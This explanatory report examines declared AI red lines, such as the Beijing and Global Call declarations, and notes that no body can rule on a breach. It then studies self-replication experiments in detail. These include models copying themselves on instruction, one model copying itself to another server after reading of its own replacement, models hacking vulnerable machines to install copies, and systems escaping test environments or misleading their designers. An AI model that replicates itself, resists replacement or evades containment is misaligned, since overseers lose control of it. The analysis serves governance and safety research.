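# AI red lines and who would rule on a breach

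## What has been declared, and what the declarations say about a breach

An AI red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that is meant to hold under all circumstances. Since 2024, scientists, former political leaders and civil-society organisations have proposed such limits for the most capable systems, mostly to prevent the same dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that copy themselves or escape human control. Two declarations are the best known. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly and asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

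That deadline is now days away. No institution has the authority to rule that a developer or a system has crossed one of the declared lines, and nobody has settled what would happen if one did. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* acknowledges that there is "no single global authority for AI". Signatories of the various declarations have written much more about audits, thresholds and international bodies than about a breach.

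### Kinds of line, and the steps a line needs

The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI "uses or behaviors". The Future Society, a non-profit behind the Call, compiled *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) from expert discussions. The report adds a third category, capabilities.

A use line limits what people do with a system. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority. A behaviour line limits what the system itself does. Under the Beijing statement, for example, no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. A capability line limits what a system is able to do, whether or not it does it. The Beijing statement includes one of these too, declaring that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.

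What counts as a breach depends on the kind of line. Somebody crosses the use line only by handing over the launch authority, and a system crosses the behaviour line only by acting. A developer can cross a capability line in its own laboratory without harming anyone or leaving any trace except a test result. The Global Call's organisers treat behaviour and capability lines as one kind when they explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do" and list systems capable of replicating themselves under that heading. An investigator would need the record of an event to show that a behaviour line had been crossed, and a measurement for a capability line.

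A red line of any kind needs four steps before it can bind anyone. The first is a definition precise enough for a test to give a yes-or-no answer. The second is fact-finding, which establishes what happened or what a system can do, but not whether anyone broke a rule. The third is a ruling, an authoritative decision on whether a developer or system has crossed a given line. The fourth is a response, which can range from a demand for information to a halt, a fine or sanctions.

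Anti-doping in sport roughly follows four steps: a sports body publishes a list of banned substances, a laboratory reports what it found in a sample, a panel decides whether the athlete committed an offence, and a suspension follows. Discussions of AI can easily lose this separation between reporting evidence and ruling on it. The Future Society, for instance, expects the monitoring of AI incidents to supply the evidence that people need to "identify, refine, and enforce" red lines. It may well be right about the evidence, but someone with authority must still decide whether that evidence shows a breach before a red line can be enforced.

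### The five Beijing lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its authors called their list non-exhaustive. In substance it runs:

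- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system should not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
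- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out autonomous cyberattacks that lead to serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Three of the five are capability lines. Power seeking is a behaviour line, and the weapons line is a hybrid because it depends on how much more a person can do with the system's help. The deception line differs from the others in that it protects the fact-finding. If a system can reliably fool the people who test it, a clean result on the other four tests is very weak evidence that it has not crossed those lines.

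The lines depend heavily on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", none of which is defined numerically. The scientists seem to have been aware of this, because they also asked for methods to operationalise the lines before there was any meaningful risk of a crossing. Even a sympathetic paraphrase can change what such a line prohibits. FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the Dialogues' secretariat, announced the result in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) as a call to prohibit the development of systems that "can" seek power. That wording turns the only line about behaviour into a far stricter one about capability, since a system may be able to seek power and never do so.

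IDAIS lists 25 signatories for the Beijing statement. Besides the four founders, they include Geoffrey Hinton, the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher Toby Ord, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The industry signatories came mainly from Chinese companies and included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is on the list, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next statement. On the second day of the meeting, the group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement. No government signed the statement.

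The second half of the Beijing statement is a "roadmap" to enforcement. The signatories asked states to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that governments could see the most advanced systems within their borders and stem the spread of dangerous ones. Domestic regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. Countries would keep access to global markets only if their regulations met the global standards "as determined by an international audit". Multilateral institutions would have enforcement mechanisms to ensure that nobody crossed the lines.

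The audit clause comes closest to a complete procedure, with an examiner, a verdict and a consequence, but the audit covers a country's rules, not individual AI systems. Suppose a developer in a well-regulated country trains a system that can copy itself without permission. The system has crossed the first red line, but the country passes its audit and the clause provides for no consequence. A country with weak rules, meanwhile, loses market access even if none of its developers has crossed a red line. The clause could be a powerful way to get states to regulate, but it leaves open who would decide whether a particular system had crossed a line.

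The scientists specified who has to prove what, which many rule-makers leave vague. Developers must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Nobody would need to prove a breach, because the absence of a convincing demonstration would be enough. But the scientists did not say whom the developer has to convince. They also accepted means ranging from empirical evaluations to mathematical proofs, which give very different degrees of assurance. An evaluation records that the testers did not find the ability, while a proof would rule it out, at least within its assumptions. The standard of proof, meaning how sure the deciding body must be, could therefore be almost anything.

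### Venice, Shanghai and London

Six months later, the third Dialogue met in Venice and discussed how to enforce the Beijing red lines, which IT-Online described as the meeting's focus. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), discusses institutions in more detail than any other in the series.

Its main technical addition is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. This is a kind of capability threshold, a stated level of ability that is supposed to trigger particular safeguards or a halt. Limited testing is enough below the threshold, but above it the developer has to submit a safety case, which the signatories describe as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Third parties with access to the developer's staff,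 systems and records would audit the developer's claims before deployment, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down when it operates outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

Under the Venice statement, developers would have to make their demonstration to domestic authorities, and a panel of experts might hold a veto. The Beijing statement named no one to receive the demonstration. For a capability line, it is probably right to put the decision before deployment or further development, since the point is to stop before the crossing. But the panel would be deciding whether to give permission, and rejecting a safety case would mean only that it found the argument for safety inadequate, not that a system had crossed a line. For a model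 that passes review and later turns out to have crossed one, the Venice signatories propose authorities that "detect and respond" to incidents and a global contingency plan for severe ones. They do not describe a procedure for deciding whether the crossing took place.

At the international level, they proposed a body that would bring national AI safety authorities together. It would make sure that states adopt at least registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response. Over time it could also set standards for verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules. States that fail to implement the regime would again be penalized through conditional access to markets.

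The fourth Dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with deception. Its signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. If that is correct, some systems may have been close to the fifth Beijing line, or over it, sixteen months after its publication, and no one had the job of deciding whether any had crossed it. The group called for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines". IDAIS summarises these red lines as actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate on standards and verification. Concordia AI's newsletter on AI safety in China called the result the "Shanghai Consensus" in its *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference.

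"Verifiable" was a useful addition because it requires that outsiders be able to check a line. Outsiders can often check an action more easily than an ability, but the drawback of moving towards actions is that the system has already acted by then. The proposed body would coordinate, which is a modest power compared with the enforcement mechanisms of the Beijing text.

The 2026 Dialogue met from 17 to 19 April at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), an announcement by Ya-Qin Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University. The subject had narrowed to attacks that people carry out with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expect non-state actors with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and expect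 biological misuse to follow soon after. They urged states to recognise the common threat and commit to coordinated prevention. The university lists three priorities, which are protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on the most advanced models and building the capacity to evaluate them. The list includes neither red lines nor a body to police them. At least for this meeting, the series in which the Beijing lines began had turned to defending against capabilities that its members expected to spread anyway. Several of the scientists signed other calls for international oversight later in the year, so the change doesn't show that they had given up on the idea.

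### The Global Call

The idea gained many more supporters between the Shanghai and London meetings. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley organised it. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported support from more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By late July 2026 the campaign claimed over 300 individuals and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

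Some signatories work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch. It also expected little effect on governance, largely because the US government opposed international rules of this kind.

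The text itself is four short paragraphs, and no line appears in it. The organisers are open about this: the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and scientists and diplomats are to work out the definitions together. Instead they offer examples. The use lines among them would prohibit:

- delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
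- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human;
- AI-generated child abuse material and the manipulation of minors;
- mass manipulation by systems that persuade better than human experts.

The list of behaviours covers the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation, and any system that its operators could not terminate immediately if they lost control of it.

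The campaign's examples improve on the Beijing wording in one respect, because they prohibit development, deployment, release or use, which are things people and companies do. The Beijing wording restricts the AI system itself ("No AI system should..."), which nobody can fine or summon to a hearing. Whoever eventually rules on a breach will need a respondent, and under the campaign's wording that can be a person or a company.

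There is a reasonable case for leaving the lines open. A text that names no line can attract signatures from both OpenAI's chief scientist and PauseAI, which wants AI development paused, and governments bound by a treaty will want to write its prohibitions themselves. The campaign adds that specialist bodies are better placed to draft lines in their own fields. It cites a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing the ways AI might assist chemical weapons. The drawback is that the signatories have agreed only that there should be lines, and nobody can breach that agreement. The organisers reply that views are converging. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in each of six workshops across five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons,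 mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence of common ground, but the campaign convened the workshops itself, which limits how independent the answers could be. Agreeing on an area of risk is also much easier than agreeing on a threshold within it.

The organisers propose enforcing the lines in three layers. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law and set up regulators to license advanced systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could develop standard audit protocols and independently verify that systems from any company or country comply. The organisers think the existing network of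 national AI safety institutes could do some of that work. Elsewhere they write that any treaty should include an independent body, appointed by its parties, to oversee implementation.

The organisers' answer covers fact-finding well, with two sets of auditors. It also covers the response to a breach well, as long as the offender is a company and its own government is willing to act. But if the verification body reports that a model can replicate itself and the national regulator accepts the developer's contrary results, there is no rule about whose finding prevails. The answer also doesn't cover a breach by a state, which matters for at least two of the organisers' own examples, since governments command nuclear forces and run most mass surveillance.

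The Call's signatories asked governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' list of next steps is less demanding. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and that the UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce an outcome document with clear and verifiable ones. For the end of the year, they proposed either the start of a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement from willing states to launch talks on a treaty. Either would begin negotiations rather than complete them. Anyone judging in January 2027 whether the Call succeeded will have to say which version they are using, because the organisers' version is far easier to satisfy.

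### What scientists and campaigners asked for next

A year after the launch, two of the three organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, returned to the General Assembly with a narrower demand. On 24 September 2026 they joined AI Safety Connect, which organises AI safety events around UN meetings, in publishing its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The signatories want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". They welcomed a statement in favour of human control of AI that more than 27 heads of state and government had signed that week, and asked for more.

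The signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". These three verbs correspond closely to definition, fact-finding and ruling. Companies also control the response, through the safety frameworks in which they publish their capability thresholds and what they will do on reaching them. The signatories propose taking these steps away from the companies one at a time. Governments would base a common threshold on the companies' existing limits, and independent parties would verify it. Auditors would decide the scope of tests and incident investigations and would be free to publish what they find. An independent authority would have the power to enforce regulation, and developers would have to show it that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. For emergencies, the signatories want an international response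 capacity with "appropriate shutdown mechanisms".

Of all the declarations, this one goes furthest in naming who would rule on a breach, but it leaves some doubt about where that authority would sit. Its first demand is for an authority that enforces, which could be a national regulator. It closes by calling for negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority "capable of verifying" them, which might not have the power to enforce them. By 28 September, four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it.

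A limit that lasts until something is safe is also closer to a conditional moratorium than to a red line, which is supposed to hold under all circumstances. Someone would have to rule on when the condition is met, as well as on whether a company has gone ahead before then. There was a practical reason for the change, though the campaigners may not have had it in mind. The first Beijing line covers only self-improvement without explicit human approval. A company that deliberately sets its models to work on their successors has given that approval, so the line, read literally, does not apply.

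Other campaigners put pressure on companies directly. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, responded to the leaders' statement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had also signed the civil-society text. Two months later, on 18 November, the institute named a company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the latest of these campaign statements. Public condemnation is a kind of response, and it can hurt a company. But no one had ruled on the charge before the institute published it, and a company that thinks such a charge is unfair can contest it only in public.

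The scientists' next request came on 13 October 2026, when around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It followed several incidents in which models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside organisations. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories want such models kept off external networks at first and placed under independent oversight, and consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, lists three demands: developers should adopt high-assurance containment; governments should work with AI and security experts to found an international body that writes standards for running models with internet access;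 and developers should report containment failures to that body and, in time, to the public.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the incidents were mainly engineering failures and are little evidence of existential risk. The two sides are fairly close on the facts. The people who wrote the letter called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and thought stronger isolation could have prevented them. They disagree with LeCun about what the lapses are evidence of, and about whether companies will fix them without an outside body watching.

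A breach would be easier to rule on under the letter than under the earlier declarations, because whether a model got out of its test environment can often be determined from logs, without deciding what counts as "undue" power. However, the new body would set standards and keep a register. None of the three demands would give it the power to declare that a developer has broken a standard, or to do anything about it beyond eventual publication.

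The table sets the declarations side by side. "Blank" means that the signatories or organisers assigned the step to nobody.

| Declaration | Who would find the facts | Who would rule on a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Developers, who must show that their systems will not cross the lines; international auditors, for national rules only | Blank for a system; the auditors for a country's regulations | Loss of market access for the country; unspecified "enforcement mechanisms" |
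| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Developers, independent auditors and domestic authorities | Domestic authorities, possibly with independent experts, before training or release; blank afterwards | Refusal of approval; contingency plans; market penalties for states |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers, with an international body coordinating verification | Blank | Blank |
| London Dialogue, April 2026, in the summary by Tsinghua University | Better evaluation capacity, with no body named | Blank | Blank |
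| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, text of the Call | Blank | Blank | Unspecified "robust enforcement mechanisms" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, organisers' answers | A technical verification body and national audits | National regulators, by implication; blank for states and for conflicting findings | Severe penalties under national law; blank for states |
| AI Safety Connect and partners, 24 September 2026 | Independent auditors; companies, which must report and investigate incidents | An independent authority, level unspecified | Enforcement of regulation; shutdown mechanisms in a crisis |
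| Scientists' letter, 13 October 2026, as in CNA and Tamindir | Developers, reporting to an international registry | Blank | Eventual publication of the incident |

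## Turning a declared line into a test, with self-replication as the example

If governments filled the blanks in that table and gave a panel the power to rule on breaches, the panel's first case would probably concern self-replication. The Beijing statement lists that line first, and a group of researchers has claimed since December 2024 that existing systems have crossed it. The panel would have to apply a rule that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The published experiments can support either ruling, depending on how the panel reads a few of those words, even though the rule sounds clear, at least about copying.

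### Fudan University's announcement

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two systems had crossed the line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two language models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers connected each model to scaffolding, which is software that lets a model issue commands to a computer, read the results and plan its next step. They then told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the same machine, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a second copy was running at the end, worked like the original and could keep running without it. The Qwen system succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama system in five, and neither refused the instruction in any trial.

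The researchers chose downloadable models because a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 runs only on its developer's servers. A copied agent would still call those servers and would stop working when the developer switched them off. The researchers also had to check exactly what was running when a trial ended, because the Llama system sometimes failed by starting a dummy server and treating it as its model. A tester who only checked for a second process could have recorded these failures as successes.

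In March 2025 the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues). It tested 32 systems built from models by Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and others, with ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like another computer. The researchers supplied the credentials, but the system had to work out how to use them, transfer its own files, install missing software and start everything up. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it replied. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes.

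Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the researchers write "nine" in some passages. The highest success rate was 70%, and one model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in 30% of its trials. The highest rate was probably lower than the first study's 90% because the task was harder.

In nearly all of these trials, a person had told the system to copy itself. In the exception, a system read a notice about its own replacement, with instructions to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and set up a copy of itself on another server. Pan and colleagues present this as replication without explicit instruction. That is literally true, but an order to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy. They also give no success rate for this scenario, so it shows only that such a case can occur.

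Their working definition is more careful than anything in the declarations. It requires a system to autonomously create a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. Because nobody may help the system, the definition covers "assistance" in the Beijing sentence, but it does not mention "approval".

### What other testers counted as success

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested their own models and reached far more reassuring conclusions. According to Pan and colleagues, both companies broke replication into component tasks, such as installing a small model made by another company, and did not ask for a complete copy of the system under test. OpenAI declined to count some of o1's apparent passes because the model had quietly used an easier model than the one specified. DeepMind's agents got stuck in loops or guessed. Pan and colleagues replied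 that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their scaffolding for anyone to check.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also measures the components of self-replication. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations covering the steps a system would need to take: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, installing itself there, and staying there. According to the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later steps.

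The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying spontaneously. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. This caution is sensible, because a model that passes each step separately may still fail to complete them in sequence. The institute also defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves *without being explicitly prompted*, so Fudan's main trials would not count as self-replication under its definition.

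Nobody was responsible for confirming or rejecting Fudan's claim. The UK institute was well placed to try, but the self-replication section of its report does not mention the Fudan papers. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its o3-mini model could still complete only a few of the key sub-tasks. This finding contrasts with Fudan's, but it concerns a different model and different tasks, so it does not refute Fudan's claim.

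The most demanding test so far came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) no longer gave the system access to the target. The system had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and then install a working model there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests. The last column of the table gives successes as a share of all runs, so a refusal counts as a failure.

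| Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
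| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. Every target was easy, with a single weakness and no defences, so the experiment shows little about well-protected computers.

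The most impressive figure in the table, 81%, does not measure strict self-replication, because Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights and installed somebody else's model, Qwen3.5-122B. The Beijing statement covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", and Qwen3.5-122B was clearly weaker, at least on this task. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 has the skills to replicate a model. Whether it could copy *itself* depends mostly on how well Anthropic guards the weights.

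### What the panel would have to settle first

Taken literally, the Beijing sentence prohibits a capability. Stuart Russell, one of the Dialogues' founders, would instead forbid attempts to self-replicate, "successful or otherwise", because they indicate unacceptable intent, according to a passage that Pan and colleagues quote. A system that could replicate itself but never tried would therefore breach the literal Beijing line but not Russell's. His rule fits the Fudan trials badly because the intent in those trials was the researchers'.

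The panel would also have to decide where a system must demonstrate the ability. In the real world, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, a system would need to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. That is probably much harder than anything in the published tests. But a fully realistic test would mean releasing a system onto other people's computers, which is what the line is supposed to prevent. A panel that wants to rule before that happens has to accept a simplified test and decide how much to discount the result.

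"Approval" is the hardest term to apply. The person who typed Fudan's instruction plainly approved of the copying. However, the Beijing text requires both approval *and* assistance, so on a strict reading a system that copies itself unaided at a person's request still crosses the line. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 described nearly the same danger as replication without "explicit human approval or permission", and under their wording the request would be a complete defence. Neither text specifies whether approval must come from the developer, the user or the owner of the machine receiving the copy. It is also unclear whether each copy needs its own approval; in Palisade's chain, one prompt covered three copies.

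Even a signed approval may not show that a person reviewed the step. Participants in the Athens Roundtable, the expert meeting behind The Future Society's report, worried that outsiders can hardly tell real review from rubber-stamping. They were discussing military systems, but the same difficulty applies to self-replication.

Results depend heavily on the tools a tester gives the model. Fudan's scaffolding made the model list what it was missing and plan three steps ahead. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised average success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40%, compared with the strongest model in a minimal set-up. A model could therefore cross the line without retraining if someone published better scaffolding for it.

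The test must also specify how often a system has to succeed. Pan and colleagues count a system as able to self-replicate if it succeeds once in ten trials. If the line required success more than half the time, the Llama system in their first study would have fallen one success short of crossing it. A good argument for the low bar is that a system that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of producing at least one copy in ten independent attempts, and the copy can then make attempts of its own. The argument is weaker where a failed attempt would alert somebody.

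Refusals further complicate the count and raise the question of which version of a model a panel should judge. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues left those runs out, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but a panel judging the product as sold would count them, more than halving the success rate. For downloadable models, it makes sense to judge the least restrained version anyone could make, since users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. Developers can update closed models at any time, so the panel would first need to know exactly which version it was judging. The Athens participants suggested that developers make tamper-proof commitments about a system's capabilities and constraints before release, so that nobody could quietly change the record afterwards.

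### Two readings, opposite rulings

Suppose one panel member thinks the line is about ability. She would say a system crosses it if it has ever produced a working, independent copy of itself without a person helping with the steps. She would not count a request to start as help, and the setting would not matter much to her, because copying in a laboratory still demonstrates the ability.

A second member thinks the line is about control. He notes that the signatories feared systems that multiply against people's wishes, and that they deliberately wrote "without explicit human approval". On his reading, a system crosses the line only if it could copy itself under realistic conditions without anyone's approval. He would not count a system that makes a copy on request, on a machine prepared for the purpose, because it has done what its operators wanted.

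| Result | Ability reading | Control reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024: two systems, told to copy themselves | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025: 11 of 32 systems, told to copy themselves | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025: one system, told only to keep running | Crossed | Arguable |
| UK AI Security Institute: over 60% on separate component tasks | Not shown | Not crossed |
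| Air and colleagues: Qwen models copying themselves | Crossed | Not crossed, but closer, since they obtained their own access |
| Air and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 copying a Qwen model | Not shown | Not crossed |

Both members are being reasonable. The first probably has the better case on the text alone, because of the words "be able to". But her reading makes the approval clause almost redundant, because a system that can copy itself when asked can generally also do it unasked, unless something outside the model prevents it.

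The second member's reading gives the clause a purpose. But whoever runs a test has usually approved the copying, so if his reading is applied strictly, hardly any laboratory result could show that a system had crossed the line. The panel would find out only after the system had escaped.

One way to make sense of both halves of the sentence is to judge the whole deployment and not the model alone. A system would then be inside the line if copying it required some action that only a person could take, such as releasing a key to the weights. This would suit closed models fairly well, but it would put every sufficiently skilled downloadable model over the line on the day of its release, since its developer has already given the weights to everyone. Some of the scientists who signed the Beijing statement might welcome that result, but the statement doesn't mention open release, and developers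 of downloadable models would certainly contest it.

### Proposals for better drafting

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which Russell and other members of one of its expert councils contributed, lists three characteristics of an effective and enforceable line. The line should be clear, with the prohibited behaviour well defined and measurable. A violation should be obviously unacceptable, a severe harm by the standards of most societies. The line should also be universal, applying across contexts, countries and times. The contributors add that compliance should require real safety engineering, not just a filter on the system's outputs.

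They admit that several of their own examples fail these tests. What counts as useful advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the person asking already knows. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the categories that discrimination law protects.

Their self-replication line is simpler than the Beijing one and prohibits AI systems from autonomously creating copies of themselves. This is a behaviour line, and under the article's general rule for such lines a human request is no excuse, so the Fudan systems would have breached it. Dropping the approval clause makes the line clearer, but the behaviour it prohibits is less obviously unacceptable. The line would prohibit an agent from starting a second instance of itself on its owner's server because the owner is busy, which few people would consider a severe harm. The contributors may not have intended this, since elsewhere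 in the article they refer to "unauthorized self-replication".

A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, proposes that policymakers draft red lines by marking out one zone of definitely acceptable behaviour and another of definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its contributors expect this to be easier for self-replication than for power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

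The method works quite well on the evidence above. An engineer telling a tool to start ten more instances of a model on the company's own servers is clearly in the acceptable zone, while a system breaking into a stranger's computer unasked and leaving a working copy of itself there is clearly in the unacceptable one. The Fudan and Palisade experiments are useful because they lie in between, and a drafting committee would have to decide which side each one is on.

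The same post shows that the method is harder to apply to other red lines. For power-seeking, its contributors tentatively suggest a ban on any action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That ban would arguably cover a programming agent installing useful software.

At the Athens Roundtable, which met in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to draft lines in seven areas. The Future Society stresses that the results had notable support but not full consensus. Participants named attempted self-replication as an unacceptable risk but wrote no line against it. Instead, they proposed restricting what a system would need to replicate. Developers would have to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them, and bar them from large financial and cloud-computing services.

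This rule could be an improvement, because an inspector can check a model's permissions far more easily than its abilities. It also puts the duty on a company, which can answer a charge. But the participants doubted it would work, because a capable model might exploit a flaw in its environment or persuade a person to act for it. The rule would probably also outlaw some of the agents that businesses use to manage their cloud servers.

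For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several participants preferred relying on the existing treaties to writing new definitions, with courts and treaty bodies extending the old prohibitions to AI. Drafters could use the list that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began in March 2026 to decide which kinds of AI help to cover. They would still have to decide how much help is too much, and what training to assume the person receiving it has. Uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI, could measure that help, though the Athens participants suggested them in connection with manipulation.

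### Precise lines and broad ones

With all six choices made, a self-replication line might put a developer in breach if the released version of its model, with refusals disabled and the best public scaffolding, produces a working copy of itself in at least one of 20 attempts on a machine for which it has no credentials. Two laboratories could apply this test and would usually agree on the result, but several of the choices are arbitrary. There is no deep reason for 20 attempts, and the result would depend on how secure the target machine was.

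A line this precise would become outdated quickly. Fudan's first test, a copy on the same machine, made headlines in December 2024, and by May 2026 a model had made a chain of copies across three continents. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 16% success rate in Palisade's test, well below a hypothetical limit of 50%. The next version far exceeded that limit three months later. The Athens participants saw the same problem with limits based on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power.

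A precise limit also shows developers how far they can go. If the panel counted refusals as failures, a company could bring a model under the limit by training it to decline more often, without making it any less able to replicate. One successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards) would then put the model over the line. A company could also withhold the one tool the test required and leave its customers to add it. Some of this happens with any numerical rule. It is tolerable where a near miss does little harm, but a red line is supposed to mark a danger that nobody should approach.

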